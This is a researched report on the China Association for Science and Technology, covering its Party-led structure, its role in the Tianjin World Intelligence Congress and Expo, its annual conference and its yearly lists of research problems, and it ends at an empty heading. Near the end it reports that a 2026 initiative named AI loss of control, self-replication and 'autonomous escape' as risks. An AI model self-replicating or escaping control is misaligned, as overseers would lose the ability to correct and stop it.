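# The China Association for Science and Technology, the World Intelligence Congress and Its Other AI Forums

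## What the China Association for Science and Technology is and what hosting a conference means

The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST) is the national federation of Chinese scientific and engineering societies. It runs science education programmes and the national science museum, recommends scientists for awards, and represents China in international scientific bodies. It also puts on conferences, and since 2017 several of these have dealt with artificial intelligence. CAST was one of nine hosts of the World Intelligence Congress, a yearly AI conference and exhibition in the northern port city of Tianjin. In 2024 the congress became an expo under the governments of Tianjin and Chongqing. CAST also holds its own annual conference, and in 2019 it launched an international forum. Speakers at these events have talked about AI governance, meaning the laws, standards, norms and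 institutions that steer how people build and use AI, and AI safety has begun to appear on the programmes. How much these events matter depends on what kind of body CAST is and what it means in China for such a body to host a conference.

### Legal standing and duties

CAST was formed in September 1958. According to *About Us*, the profile on its English website, it grew out of a meeting of scientific organisations held on the eve of the founding of the People's Republic in 1949. The meeting led to the creation of two national bodies the following year, a federation of natural science societies and an association for popularising science, which merged in 1958 to form CAST. The Communist Party's Central Committee approved the merger, according to *China Association for Science and Technology 2019 Budget*, a translation from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology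 (CSET). CAST now has 210 national member societies, plus local branches across the country.

In English, CAST calls itself China's largest "non-governmental organization" of scientific and technological professionals. Article 1 of its charter as amended in May 2021, 中国科协's *中国科学技术协会章程* (2021) (中国科协 is CAST's Chinese short name), instead calls it a "people's organisation" (*renmin tuanti*) led by the Communist Party, and a bridge between the Party and government on one side and scientists and engineers on the other. The official trade union federation and the Communist Youth League belong to the same category. Such organisations are not ministries, so "non-governmental" is accurate in a narrow sense, but it does not mean that CAST is independent. CSET's translators describe CAST as "run by the Communist Party". Article 4 of the charter supports that description, since it gives the leading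 role to CAST's Party group, a committee of senior Party members inside the organisation that sets its direction and makes sure it carries out Party policy.

The member societies are learned societies for particular fields. To join, a society needs, among other things, at least 1,000 individual members, full-time staff and a working Party organisation. A member must accept CAST's leadership and carry out the tasks CAST gives it. CAST restated this obligation in its membership rules, *中国科学技术协会团体会员管理办法* (2023). A society cannot leave without the approval of CAST's standing committee.

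Even so, a society also has its own members and ties to bodies other than CAST. The China Instrument and Control Society has over 50,000 individual members, 40 specialist branches and eight journals, according to its budget statement (中国仪器仪表学会, 2026). It is registered with the Ministry of Civil Affairs and supervised by CAST, but its institutional home is the China Machinery Industry Federation. When a society like this organises a conference session, the idea may have come from CAST, the industry or the society's own members.

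Local branches have a different kind of divided loyalty. Under the charter, a provincial or city association works under the Party committee of its own province or city and receives only "guidance" from the association above it. 北京市科学技术协会's *2026年度部门预算信息公开* (2026), the Beijing association's budget, describes the association as led by the city's Party committee. Much of the branches' money is also local. The Shanghai association expects about 133 million of its 155 million yuan for 2026 to come from the city treasury, according to its budget (上海市科学技术协会, 2026). A branch that helps with a conference in its own city is therefore working for the city at least as much as for CAST's headquarters.

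CAST's duties fill ten articles of the charter. Most concern academic exchange, public understanding of science, young talent, research integrity and the interests of scientists. A few come close to AI governance:

- CAST organises scientists to take part in studying, advising on and drafting science policy, laws and regulations.
- It arranges for member societies to take on work that the government delegates, including the development of technical standards.
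- It promotes research ethics, and takes part in international scientific affairs and "global science and technology governance".

None of the ten articles lets CAST license an AI model, inspect a company or fine anybody. It can discipline only its own member societies, and the heaviest penalty is expulsion. Binding rules on AI come from the legislature and government departments. In the week of CAST's 2026 congress, *科技盛会发出“动员令” 中国奋力迈向科技强国建设新征程* (彭, 2026) quoted a promise of faster AI legislation from Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's planning agency. CAST can advise on such a law. It can also influence the law by bringing together the people who will argue over it, though that influence is hard to trace from the outside.

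### Who runs it

On paper, authority in CAST starts with a national congress, which meets every five years, adopts the charter and elects a national committee. The committee elects the chair, the vice-chairs and a standing committee. The chair nominates a secretariat, headed by a first secretary, for the standing committee to approve. The secretariat handles the daily work, and the number of its meetings suggests that it makes most of the decisions. CAST (2025) reported in a review of its year that the national committee elected in 2021 had reached its ninth meeting by February 2025. The secretariat of the same term has met at least 117 times, and it revised the rules of a training scheme for doctoral students at its 117th meeting, according to a notice from 中国科协 (2026).

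The most recent congress, the eleventh, opened in Beijing on 8 July 2026 as part of a larger meeting that included the national science awards and the assemblies of the two national academies. Xi Jinping attended, as People's Daily Online's *Xi calls for advancing Chinese modernization through sci-tech innovation* (2026) reported. Cai Qi, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's top leadership body, later set out what the Party wanted from science associations. Xinhua's *Senior CPC official calls on sci-tech workers to serve country through innovation* (2026) reports that he asked them to strengthen ideological guidance, align their work with national development priorities and extend their services to emerging sectors. The longer Chinese report, 新华网's *中国科协第十一次全国代表大会举行第二次全体会议 蔡奇到会祝贺并代表党中央致词* (2026), adds that he also asked Party committees and governments at every level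 to improve their leadership of the associations. Neither report mentions AI by name among the tasks, though AI companies would presumably count as an emerging sector.

On 10 July the delegates elected 348 members of the national committee, passed a development plan for 2026 to 2030 and amended the charter. The congress's explanation of the amendment, as reported in *中国科协第十一次全国代表大会闭幕* (高, 2026), concerned CAST's bridging role and did not suggest any regulatory powers.

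The new committee met the next day and elected Wang Guangqian as chair, along with 16 vice-chairs. It made his predecessor, Wan Gang, honorary chair (CPPCC National Committee's *Wang Guangqian elected chairman of CAST National Committee* (2026) is the official English account). Wan, a former minister of science and technology, had been chair since June 2016, according to 财新网's *人事观察｜中国科协换届 王光谦接替万钢任主席* (2026), a report by the business news outlet Caixin. Audiences in Tianjin heard Wan more often than any other CAST figure. Wang, born in 1962, is a hydraulic engineer from Tsinghua University who spoke at CAST's own international events within three months of his election. He is also a vice-chairman of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, the country's top political advisory body, and, as 香港中通社's *王光謙當選中國科協主席* (2026) noted, a leading member of the China Democratic League,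 one of the small parties that accept Communist Party leadership.

He Junke became first secretary of the new secretariat on the same day, renewing an appointment that Caixin had reported in June 2023. He is also one of the 16 vice-chairs, and two days later he chaired a meeting of CAST's Party group as its secretary, as 高 (2026) reported in *中国科协党组研究深入学习宣传贯彻“科协十一大”精神工作*. He therefore heads both the Party group, which leads CAST politically, and the secretariat, which runs it from day to day. The chair represents CAST in public, and the post matters for diplomacy and speeches, but a chair's speech is not a good guide to who decided to hold an event.

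In his first speech as chair, Wang told the committee that CAST's services should follow the Party's central tasks wherever they go. 刘 (2026) reported the line for Xinhua in *王光谦当选中国科协第十一届全国委员会主席*, and a fuller report by 张 (2026), *中国科协产生新一届领导机构，王光谦当选主席*, put it next to a call to break down institutional barriers to CAST's development. Leaders of people's organisations routinely talk like this, so the line is not evidence of a new policy. But it suggests that if AI safety appears on a CAST programme, it is most likely because the subject already fits the Party's agenda. Individual scientists may have pushed for it, and may care about it a great deal, but a session at a CAST forum is weak evidence of outside pressure on the authorities.

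### Hosts, organisers and supporters

Publicity for a Chinese conference usually lists the institutions behind it by rank. First comes the host (*zhuban danwei*), which holds the event in its name and bears political responsibility for it. The organiser (*chengban danwei*), often a learned society, a university or a local agency, does the practical work, such as booking rooms, inviting speakers and registering guests. A supporting body (*zhichi danwei*) contributes its name, contacts or sometimes money, but has no fixed duties. English versions translate these terms inconsistently, and "organizer" can mean either of the first two, so the Chinese text is more reliable.

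A training course from June 2025 shows the division of labour, although it had nothing to do with AI. CAST's Party school has a programme that teaches young scientists about national conditions, and the Chinese Chemical Society organised one class in it, according to the society's annual report (中国化学会, 2026). The five-day class had 83 participants, among them doctoral students whom CAST supports through a talent scheme. It covered Party theory, the "spirit of scientists" and research skills. The programme and its purpose belonged to the Party school, and the society ran a class for its own field. Someone who saw only the society's name might think the course was its own initiative. We can't tell from either organisation's role who chose a particular lecturer.

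This uncertainty grows with the number of hosts. A ministry's name on a poster means that the ministry agreed to be listed. Local officials and companies look for such official backing and take it as a sign that the subject is safe and the event worth attending. But the ministry only has to sign its approval, while somebody else spends months drawing up the programme.

Joint notices show that partners can share the work very unevenly. In April 2026 eight national bodies, including the ministries of education and of science and technology, signed a plan for teaching research ethics, 中国科协's *2026年全国科学道德和学风建设宣讲教育工作要点* (2026). The document has a CAST serial number, and CAST's provincial branches lead the work in their regions and email their yearly summaries to CAST. CAST was plainly the working partner, and the others were closer to co-signatories. 中国科协 (2024) issued a notice with 20 other departments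 for the 2024 national science popularisation day, under which each department and locality arranged its own activities. AI was one of many suggested subjects. A host list alone doesn't show whether CAST is doing the work or is just one name among nine.

### Three questions about an event

To distinguish CAST's role in an event from everyone else's, it helps to know whether CAST was a named host, who spoke for it, and what was issued at the event and in whose name.

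When CAST is a named host, it is answerable for the event as a whole but not for each panel. The connection is looser if CAST is only a supporter or if a member society organised one session. If CAST is not listed at all, a speech by its chair is a guest appearance. A speaker's post matters as much as the person. Wang Guangqian can appear as chair of CAST, as a national political adviser or as a senior figure in his party. Wan Gang has been an honorary chair since July 2026, which gives him a title but no office. A professor who belongs to a member society normally speaks only for himself or herself, even at a CAST event.

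What an event issues or signs is its outcome, and speeches do not count as one. A speech can announce a policy or float an idea, but the audience takes on no obligation by listening. Outcomes differ a good deal in how far they commit anyone:

1. A list of topics or research problems commits nobody, not even to work on them. It can still steer attention, and perhaps grant applications.
2. A report or white paper commits its writers to their findings, and leaves readers free to ignore the recommendations.
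3. A declaration commits those who sign it to a public position. There is usually no penalty for dropping it, so much depends on whether institutions signed, or individuals, or whether somebody simply read the text aloud on behalf of "the participants".
4. A technical standard tells developers what to do in enough detail for someone to check. The standards that Chinese societies publish are voluntary, however, and bind only those who adopt them or write them into a contract.
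5. A signed agreement names its parties and what each will do. A memorandum to "deepen cooperation" barely deserves this rank, while a contract with sums and dates fully does.

A law or regulation would rank above all five, but CAST has no power to make one. The ranking measures only commitment. For example, a contract to build a factory, signed at an AI conference, binds its parties far more tightly than a declaration on AI safety binds its signatories, but it does not affect how anyone governs AI.

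## The World Intelligence Congress in Tianjin and the expo that replaced it, 2017 to 2026

The World Intelligence Congress (WIC) met seven times in Tianjin between 2017 and 2023. It combined speeches and panels with an exhibition, robot and driving competitions, and ceremonies at which the city signed investment deals. Its successor, the World Intelligence Expo (WIE), has kept much the same mix. Wan Gang, who chaired CAST until July 2026, spoke regularly at both, but CAST was a host in only six of the ten years.

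### How CAST became a host

The World Intelligence Congress had seven hosts in 2017, and CAST was not one of them. The congress's website listed the Tianjin government, the state planning agency, the internet regulator, the ministries in charge of science and of industry, and the Chinese academies of sciences and of engineering. China Daily's *Intelligent technology conference welcomes change* (2017) lists the same seven.

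CAST joined the following year. *World Intelligence Congress to push AI and real economy integration* (Ouyang, 2018), published after a press conference that April, listed it among eight organisers, and China Daily's *The 2nd World Intelligence Congress to be held in Tianjin* (2018) called the same eight bodies hosts. A ninth, the National Radio and Television Administration, first appears in the World Intelligence Congress's press release for 2019. China Daily's *Spurring technological exchanges, innovations* (2023) still listed all nine that May. Descriptions from that time tend to name all nine as organisers of the whole series, which is wrong for the first two years.

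An official investment guide, China Daily's *The World Intelligence Congress* (2023), leaves out both CAST and the broadcasting regulator. It lists the same seven organisers as in 2017, so the writer probably copied an old description. In a press release for foreign media, the World Intelligence Congress (2019) named only Tianjin, the science ministry and the planning commission as organisers, so its publicists evidently thought CAST could be left out of a short list.

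It is unclear why CAST became a host in 2018, but Wan's departure from the Ministry of Science and Technology may explain it. He spoke at the first congress as minister, although he already chaired CAST. He had left the ministry by the second, so adding CAST as a host meant that one of the congress's most senior speakers again came from a host institution.

### The first two congresses

The first congress opened on 29 June 2017 under the theme "towards a hyper-intelligence age". It drew 3,500 participants, and 65,000 people visited the exhibition. The best-known speakers were Jack Ma of Alibaba and Robin Li of Baidu. Ma talked about smart robots putting people out of work, according to the World Federation of Engineering Organizations (WFEO, 2017), one of whose committees supported the event. Wan told the audience that AI would have a "significant effect" on society and drive a new industrial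 revolution, according to Xinhua's *World Intelligence Congress focuses on AI* (2017). The agreements announced for signature that week included one between Tianjin and the Chinese Academy of Engineering on an AI development strategy, and one with Alibaba's financial affiliate to make Tianjin a "cash-free city".

The 2018 theme was "The Age of Intelligence: New Progress, New Trends and New Efforts". Wan, now speaking as CAST's chair, said that AI would change the economy, people's lives and how they think, and that China should develop it faster, according to Beijing Review's *Pursuing Smart Development* (2018). He also asked for more work on algorithms, materials and sensors, and said that AI would change the structure of employment, China Services Info's *AI technology to help in intelligent transformation* reported. The heads of JD, Haier and Foxconn then described how they were automating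 their warehouses and factories. The effect on jobs was the only social problem with AI that reporters recorded from either year.

### 2019: a letter from Xi and a promise of rules

The third congress, from 16 to 19 May 2019, was the most international so far. UNESCO and WFEO supported it, and the organisers counted more than 1,450 delegates from 40 countries and regions. WFEO's support came partly through a local connection. Gong Ke, who chaired the WFEO committee that backed the 2017 congress, was president of Nankai University in Tianjin at the time. He was still chairing sessions at the event in 2024.

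Xi Jinping sent the congress a letter dated 16 May, and Li Hongzhong, Tianjin's Party secretary, read it out at the opening. According to Xinhua's *Xi sends congratulatory letter to World Intelligence Congress* (2019), Xi wrote that AI was having far-reaching effects on economic development, social progress and global governance. He hoped that participants would build consensus and cooperate to promote the technology's "healthy development". The letter, as reported, mentioned global governance as something that AI affects and did not propose any rules for AI.

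The science minister, Wang Zhigang, was much more specific. He said that China was drafting regulations and standards for AI and would publish them soon, and he called for international cooperation on laws, ethical norms and international rules. *President stresses AI's role in growth* (Yang, Fan and Ouyang, 2019) reported the remarks, and the organisers repeated them in a press release. This is the clearest message about AI governance reported from the seven congresses, and it came from a ministry. Tsinghua University's *[Intelligence Congress] Exciting!* records that Wan attended as CAST's chair and toured the exhibition with Li, but no report of a keynote by him that year has turned up.

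In *World Intelligence Congress in N. China showcases latest trends*, a report for the state broadcaster CGTN, Zheng (2019) wrote that the congress paid "great attention" to AI ethics and regulation. Zheng's only examples were officials' statements about future laws and a remark by Thomas Reichert of the Boston Consulting Group, who encouraged industry and governments to discuss how to govern AI. His firm was one of the congress's strategic partners.

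The programme offers less support for Zheng's claim. The World Intelligence Congress planned fifteen summit forums on subjects such as manufacturing, connected vehicles, safe cities, blockchain and industrial cloud services. None of the subjects it listed was ethics or law, though the list was not exhaustive. The two main forums were about new opportunities and industrial breakthroughs. The attention to governance that year seems to have come almost entirely from the opening speeches.

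### 2020 to 2023

The fourth congress took place online on 23 and 24 June 2020 because of the pandemic. Wan spoke at the opening. Yang and Fan (2020), in *The 4th World Intelligence Congress opens in Tianjin*, described the congress as a platform for releasing new technologies and their applications.

The fifth congress, in May 2021, was partly online. Its theme translates roughly as "New era of intelligence: empowering new development, intelligently building a new pattern". 樊 (2021, *第五届世界智能大会天津开幕 探索智能新时代*) counted 18 parallel forums and 12 more led by companies, on AI, manufacturing, the digital economy and smart cities. The exhibition covered 48,000 square metres, and more than 220 companies and institutions were due to show products, according to Yang and Ma (2021, *Tianjin preps for World Intelligence Congress*).

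Wan's remarks in 2022 and 2023 are better documented, though only in summaries. Two searches in Chinese found no full text of any of his keynotes, so he may have mentioned safety even if it doesn't appear in a summary.

At the sixth congress, on 24 June 2022, Wan called for making AI a universal technology that benefits all humankind, as China Daily's *Wan Gang gives keynote speech at World Intelligence Conference* (2022) reported. He also listed the features of China's new-generation AI, which in China Daily's version include "high security, and efficient performance". The organisers' press release, distributed by news aktuell, instead has "efficient security guarantee". The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either safety or security, so the translations do not show which he meant. In either case, he was praising Chinese AI for this quality, not warning about a danger.

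The other speakers in 2022 came mainly from government and business. Britain was guest country of honour, and Tom Duke, its deputy trade commissioner for China, spoke in person. An Israeli diplomat, Yuval Waks, spoke by video. Both hoped for closer ties in science, technology and trade. Gong Ke then chaired a session of twelve speakers, including the economist Thomas Sargent, managers from IBM and General Electric, and the heads of several Chinese technology companies.

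The seventh and last congress ran from 18 to 21 May 2023, with the English theme "Intelligence: Extensive Development Space, Sustainable Growth Driver". Wan said that China's AI had stayed focused on serving the real economy and supporting social development, and that this had produced a research system with Chinese characteristics. The organisers' summary, carried by PR Newswire as *The 7th World Intelligence Congress opened in Tianjin* (2023), does not mention risk. The foreign speakers were the head of a Belarusian region, Britain's trade commissioner for China, and Singapore's minister for national development, Desmond Lee, who talked about smart cities and the eco-city that Singapore and China are building in Tianjin.

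By then large language models had become a leading subject. The programme included a forum on generative AI (Ma, 2023, *2023 World Intelligence Congress to be held in Tianjin*). Zhou Hongyi, founder of the internet security company 360, said that large models could use data that industries had struggled to exploit (Huanqiu, 2023, *夯实人工智能发展底座 激荡科技创新“源头活水”*). According to China Daily's investment guide that year, participants agreed that people should "respect the laws of scientific and technological innovation and AI development". "Laws" here almost certainly means regularities, as in laws of nature, rather than legislation, and the rest of the sentence is about research and industry.

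Searches in Chinese and English found no sessions on AI ethics, law or governance at the congress or the later expo. Speakers may have raised these subjects in forums with other titles, most likely the one on generative AI.

### The merger

In 2024 the congress merged with the Smart China Expo, which Chongqing, a large city in the southwest, had held six times. China Daily's *每日一词|世界智能产业博览会 World Intelligence Expo* (2024) explained that the merger would pool the resources of two cities that report directly to the central government. Xi had written to Chongqing's expo in September 2023, so both events had his endorsement.

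The two cities take turns hosting the expo, and each seems to shape it largely on its own. Tianjin held it in 2024 and 2026, and Chongqing in 2025. The event has a single Chinese name, but Chongqing's English publicity calls it the World Smart Industry Expo. Tianjin kept the English theme of the 2023 congress for both of its expos, while Chongqing chose "AI+" and intelligent connected electric vehicles.

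The national hosts disappeared from the publicity. Xinhua's *EconomyInFocus* (2024), Tian and Zhou's *2025世界智能产业博览会在渝开幕 集中展示3000余项创新成果* (2025) and Xinhua's 2026 coverage named only the two city governments as co-hosts. Ministries still sent vice-ministers to speak, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences sent a vice-president, so bodies dropped from the host list could still take part. CAST was in the same position as the other former hosts. There is no sign that it became an official supporter, but it may have been listed as one, since news reports rarely print the full list of supporting bodies.

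### Speeches at the expo

Xi's letter of 20 June 2024 went further than his 2019 letter. He wrote that China was willing to work with other countries to deepen international cooperation on AI development and governance. The official English account is the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Xi Jinping Sends Congratulatory Letter to World Intelligence Expo 2024* (2024), and the fullest report of the day is *习近平向2024世界智能产业博览会致贺信* (2024), from the Tianjin news site Enorth.

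Wan then gave the keynote. Much of Enorth's summary repeats what he had said in 2023, including the line about the real economy and social development. The new part is a proposal to combine "self-discipline, outside discipline and law" (*zilü, talü, falü*) so that AI develops in a healthy, orderly and safe way. In other words, developers should restrain themselves, others should hold them to account, and the state should legislate. This is the most direct statement on AI governance in any summary of his Tianjin speeches, but it came near the end of a list of recommendations, after research methods, industry and talent. The summary does not specify what developers would have to refrain from or who would check on them.

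Other officials briefly mentioned safety or security. Long Teng, a vice-minister of science and technology, hoped that countries would protect it together, and Shan Zhongde, from the industry ministry, promised to balance it with development. Such remarks are standard in Chinese policy speeches, and neither official announced a measure.

Wan also spoke for CAST in Chongqing in September 2025. CAST's account of the trip, *CAST President Wan Gang meets CPC Chongqing Municipal Committee Secretary Yuan Jiajun* (2025), covers his keynote and his inspection of the city's hydrogen projects in a single sentence. It gives more space to his meeting with Chongqing's Party secretary the day before the opening, where he offered CAST's help in attracting talent, developing new industries and raising scientific literacy. The account does not mention AI governance.

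In his letter to the 2025 expo, Xi wrote that China attached great importance to both the development and the governance of AI, and he described AI as an international public good, according to *Xi Jinping Sends Congratulatory Letter to the World Smart Industry Expo 2025* (2025) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

The 2026 expo opened in Tianjin on 28 May, six weeks before CAST's congress replaced Wan. According to Xinhua's *World Intelligence Expo highlights AI-industry integration, global collaboration* (2026), Wan said that most countries still wanted win-win cooperation despite competition in AI, and that China was sharing its experience of using AI in cities, factories and farming with developing countries. Chen Jiachang, a vice-minister of science and technology, said that his ministry was making AI a priority in its cooperation with other countries. Both men were talking about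 access to AI and its uses, which matter for governance in a broad sense. Xinhua reported no remarks by either on safety.

If the cities keep taking turns, Chongqing will host the next expo in 2027. It will show whether the organisers had been inviting Wan as CAST's chair or in his own right.

### Deals, launches and reports

The congress mainly produced business deals. Tianjin signed 702 agreements at the first six congresses, with a stated investment of 543.8 billion yuan, according to China Daily's 2023 survey. Of these, 675 were for specific projects of the city's departments and districts, 19 were strategic agreements with companies such as Huawei and Tencent, and eight were with national ministries, universities and institutions. The 2019 congress accounted for 126 agreements and over 108 billion yuan, about a fifth of the total value. The parties announced these sums at signing, and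 it is not clear how much they later spent.

The organisers' other figures may also be unreliable. China Daily reported that the congress's broadcasts had more than eight billion views, roughly one for every person alive. It put Tianjin's special fund for smart manufacturing at nearly 10 billion yuan, while Ma, writing in the same week, put it at nearly 100 billion. The smaller figure is more likely, because it matches China Daily's dollar conversion and translators often make tenfold errors when converting the Chinese unit for a hundred million.

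Companies have used the expo to launch products, and a few research institutes have released reports there. The fifth congress advertised 16 reports and other results, including a study of China's digital economy and a ranking of competitiveness in digital finance. In 2026 the organisers promised more than 200 releases, which Jiemian's *World Intelligence Expo opens in Tianjin with focus on embodied AI* (2026) described as technologies, products and standards.

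One release in Chongqing did concern safety. At a side event on 5 September 2025, a vehicle research institute presented AI-SAP, a protocol for assessing the safety of intelligent cars. Chongqing Daily (2025) reported that it filled a gap in China's standards for dynamic safety testing. The protocol is more concrete than anything in the keynotes, but it covers only vehicles, and CAST had no reported part in it.

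A Chinese-language search found no declaration or initiative on AI from the congress or the expo. In 2026 the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence and 15 other bodies did draft an initiative under CAST's direction, *全球人工智能治理科技社团倡议* (2026), but they did not link it to the expo.

### A trade fair with official speeches, or a channel for governance?

The case for calling the event a trade fair is strong. The exhibition grew from 6,000 square metres in 2017 to 120,000 in 2023 and 130,000 in 2026. *Intelligence expo sees huge turnout* (Ren and Yan, 2026) reported that more than 740 companies and institutions took part in 2026. It called that year's area a record, but the 2025 event in Chongqing had the same area indoors and another 40,000 square metres outdoors. The forums were mostly about industries, and the agreements brought investment to Tianjin. A city government had good reason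 to fund the event whether or not anybody there discussed AI safety.

Still, the opening ceremonies gave Chinese leaders an audience for messages about governance. Wang Zhigang's 2019 promise of AI regulations would have interested any foreign company that planned to sell AI in China. In his 2024 and 2025 letters, Xi told foreign guests that China wanted a part in governing AI internationally. Governance grew more prominent in Xi's letters over time, even as the event became more of an exhibition.

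It is harder to show that the messages had any effect on the guests. The foreign officials who spoke were mostly trade commissioners, diplomats and politicians with other responsibilities. In 2024 the foreign speaker at the opening was the chair of an Uzbek parliamentary committee on agriculture and water, who hoped to learn about smart farming. In 2026 it was the ambassador of the United Arab Emirates, who saw opportunities in AI and the digital economy. In the published summaries, none of the foreign officials responds to what the Chinese speakers said about governance. The 2019 programme set aside an area for bilateral meetings, and officials may have discussed governance there without reporters present.

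On the public evidence, viewing the event as a trade fair explains far more of what happened. The opening did include governance messages, but they took up only a few sentences, and foreign governments could receive the most important ones without attending, because the Foreign Ministry published English accounts of Xi's 2024 and 2025 letters on the days he sent them.

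## CAST's annual conference and its yearly list of research problems, 2018 to 2026

CAST was one of several hosts in Tianjin, and its chair was later only a guest. CAST runs its own annual conference, so the sessions there and its yearly list of research problems better show which AI questions it puts to Chinese scientists. The list has included trustworthy AI and AI security. The 2026 list has nothing on AI ethics or value alignment (making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend and value), though a speaker at one of that year's sessions discussed alignment.

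### The conference and its sessions

CAST held the first annual conference in 1999. From 2006 it worked with a different provincial government each year, which used the event to promote its province (CAST, 2022). In Changsha in 2022, CAST and the Hunan government held 35 events in two days. More than 5,000 scientists, business people and others took part, in person or online. The conference included a forum on scientific journals, a contest for entrepreneurs from overseas and an exhibition on smart manufacturing. It moved to Hefei in 2023 and Nanning in 2024, and the main forums of 2025 and 2026 were in Beijing.

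The 2026 conference lasted all of July. Its theme was seizing the "commanding heights" and finding new sources of growth for China's modernisation, according to Xinhua's *第二十八届中国科协年会主论坛在京举办* (2026). The main forum took place in Beijing on 15 July, a week after CAST's national congress opened there.

Most of the scientific discussion happens in smaller sessions hosted by CAST and organised by learned societies. The national societies for rock mechanics and for highways organised a 2026 session on using AI to predict natural disasters, which drew about 80 people. 林 and 蔡 (2026), in *中国科协年会“人工智能与自然灾害监测预测预警”专题论坛举办*, reported talks on landslides, rockbursts and mountain roads, followed by a discussion of questions on which the experts disagreed. The speakers included He Manchao, president of the rock mechanics society. The session reportedly reached a clear consensus on action over data sharing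 and other matters, but 林 and 蔡 did not explain who had agreed to do what.

Many of these sessions covered AI as a tool for another field. 孙 (2026), in the China News Service report *中国科协年会多场论坛聚焦智能领域*, described further sessions on AI in spaceflight, low-altitude aviation and farming. AI's social effects have also come up. Yan and Shi (2024), covering the 2024 conference in *AI expected to improve crop yields, food security*, quoted Zhu Hengshu of the recruitment platform Boss Zhipin, who predicted that the new generation of AI would replace about 56 percent of professions.

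### How CAST chooses the problems

CAST has published the list every year since 2018. It now has three parts: scientific questions, engineering challenges and problems in industrial technology, usually ten of each. Until 2024 the nominations came mainly from the member societies, which passed CAST's call on to their own members.

In one such call, the Chinese Society for Internal Combustion Engines (2024) gave its members until 20 March to nominate problems from any field of natural science or engineering. Each entry needed about 2,000 characters on the problem, its background, recent progress and why it mattered, with the title and keywords in both Chinese and English. The society asked members to concentrate on four themes, including *anquan* (safety or security). Entries in the wrong format would not reach the selection stage.

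In 2022 CAST received 649 proposals. More than 30,000 scientists and engineers took part in recommending and assessing them, according to CAST (2022). An online vote narrowed the field, experts screened the remaining proposals, and a committee appointed by CAST made the final choice. Tencent and some other large companies took part for the first time. CAST also gave plaques to 28 societies as "excellent recommenders", which gave societies some reason to nominate problems even if they expected no money.

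The 2024 selection relied more on senior scientists. CAST (2024) reported that ten experts cut 597 proposals to 60, and 30 members of the two national academies then chose the final 30 by anonymous vote. Wan Gang presided. 陈 and 邓 (2024), in *2024重大科学问题难题权威发布*, counted 129 academicians and other experts across all the rounds.

In 2025, CAST changed the procedure by asking "strategic scientists", its term for senior researchers with a view of national needs, to nominate problems themselves. This left far fewer people able to put a problem forward. According to CAST (2025), 56 of these scientists proposed 90 problems, and a committee of 23, again headed by Wan, voted on them. In *2025重大科学与技术问题难题发布* (代, 2025), Chen Jian, a food scientist at Jiangnan University who took part, said the new method gave the list a higher vantage point because such scientists understand national strategy.

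CAST wants the list to direct researchers towards original work that makes China less dependent on foreign technology. In an announcement translated by CSET, CAST (2023) tied the list to Xi Jinping's instruction that research should start from problems. Jing Yipeng, an astrophysicist at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, described more modest uses, telling 代 that the list could guide a discipline and was also a chance to explain science to the public.

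### AI on the lists up to 2025

CAST published 219 problems between 2018 and 2024, and AI was the subject of only a few. Earlier lists included questions about how driverless vehicles could navigate without satellites and how digital roads could support automated driving. The table gives the main problems about AI itself from 2022 to 2025 and leaves out those about applying AI to other fields, such as farming or mining.

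| Year | Item | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Credible, reliable and explainable use of AI technology | Reliability |
| 2023 | How to achieve low-energy AI | Capability, at lower cost |
| 2024 | Digital humans and robots with emotions and intelligence | Capability |
| 2025 | New theory and protection systems for AI security, based on cryptography | Safety, mainly in the sense of security |
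| 2025 | A system for testing the autonomous abilities of unmanned systems in industry | Measuring capability, with some bearing on reliability |

CAST's 2022 list included trustworthy and explainable AI among its scientific questions. An AI system is explainable if people can find out why it produced a particular result. This helps with safety because a system is hard to correct when nobody knows why it failed. But a reliable and explainable system can still serve a harmful purpose, so the item covered only part of what people usually mean by AI safety.

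The published comments on the 2024 item were about what machines that imitate feelings would be able to do. They did not address ethical questions, such as whether these machines should win people's trust this way. In Global Times' *Chinese top university professor highlights need to research on robots* (2024), Gao Yue, an associate professor at Tsinghua University, described combining emotional and computational intelligence as a key direction for AI. The 2024 list may have included other AI items, because Xinhua's *China unveils major sci-tech issues for 2024* (2024) and the China Daily report named only some of the 30.

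The item closest to AI safety was on security and came in 2025 from Wang Xiaoyun, a cryptographer at Tsinghua, who explained it in People's Daily's *战略科学家为何关心这些问题难题* (2025). Developers now mostly defend AI systems by trial and error, and she hoped cryptography would let them prove mathematically that a defence works. The journal 科技导报 printed that year's full list, which includes one other AI item, in *中国科协发布十大科学、工程和产业技术难题* (2025).

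Her first example was watermarking. Fraudsters can use AI-generated pictures, and a watermark with provable properties would let a checker identify them even when they look real. Her second was the zero-knowledge proof, which proves that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Someone could use one to show that an edited picture came from a particular original without revealing the original.

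Both help protect against fraud and loss of privacy, but neither would stop an AI system from pursuing a goal its developers did not intend. Wang's broader aim of provable security might one day apply to that problem, though her published examples did not address it.

### The list of 15 July 2026

The 2026 list again had ten problems of each kind. It ranged from the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, to nuclear fusion and traditional Chinese medicine. 战, 蔡 and 林 (2026), in *中国科协发布2026重大科学问题、工程技术难题和产业技术问题*, printed all 30 titles, and AI is more prominent than in the earlier lists:

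- The scientific questions include how to measure "embodied autonomous intelligence" and how it evolves. Embodied AI acts through a physical body, such as a robot's. Another concerns networks of AI agents for 6G communications.
- The engineering challenges include space robots that explore and work on their own with the help of large AI models, data centres in space, and highly realistic artificial intelligence based on the fine structure of the whole brain.
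- The industrial problems include a new approach to designing digital systems for "network resilience" in the AI era. A resilient system keeps working, or recovers quickly, when an attack or a fault hits it.

No title mentions alignment, ethics or the control of advanced AI. The resilience item is the closest to safety, but it is about protecting digital systems in general. Measuring a robot's autonomy could also help a regulator decide where the robot can work, though the title does not mention that use.

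CAST knew about the risks the list left out. Three months earlier, *全球人工智能治理科技社团倡议*, the initiative that 16 bodies drafted under CAST's direction, had named loss of control, self-replication and "autonomous escape" as potential risks from AI and called for joint research on how to govern them. The list's focus on natural science and engineering may explain why it omitted ethics and law, but not why it omitted alignment, which is partly a technical problem. It is unclear whether nobody nominated an alignment problem or the committee preferred others. CAST's ten "foresights" of October 2026 are a separate list.

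### Do the lists have any effect?

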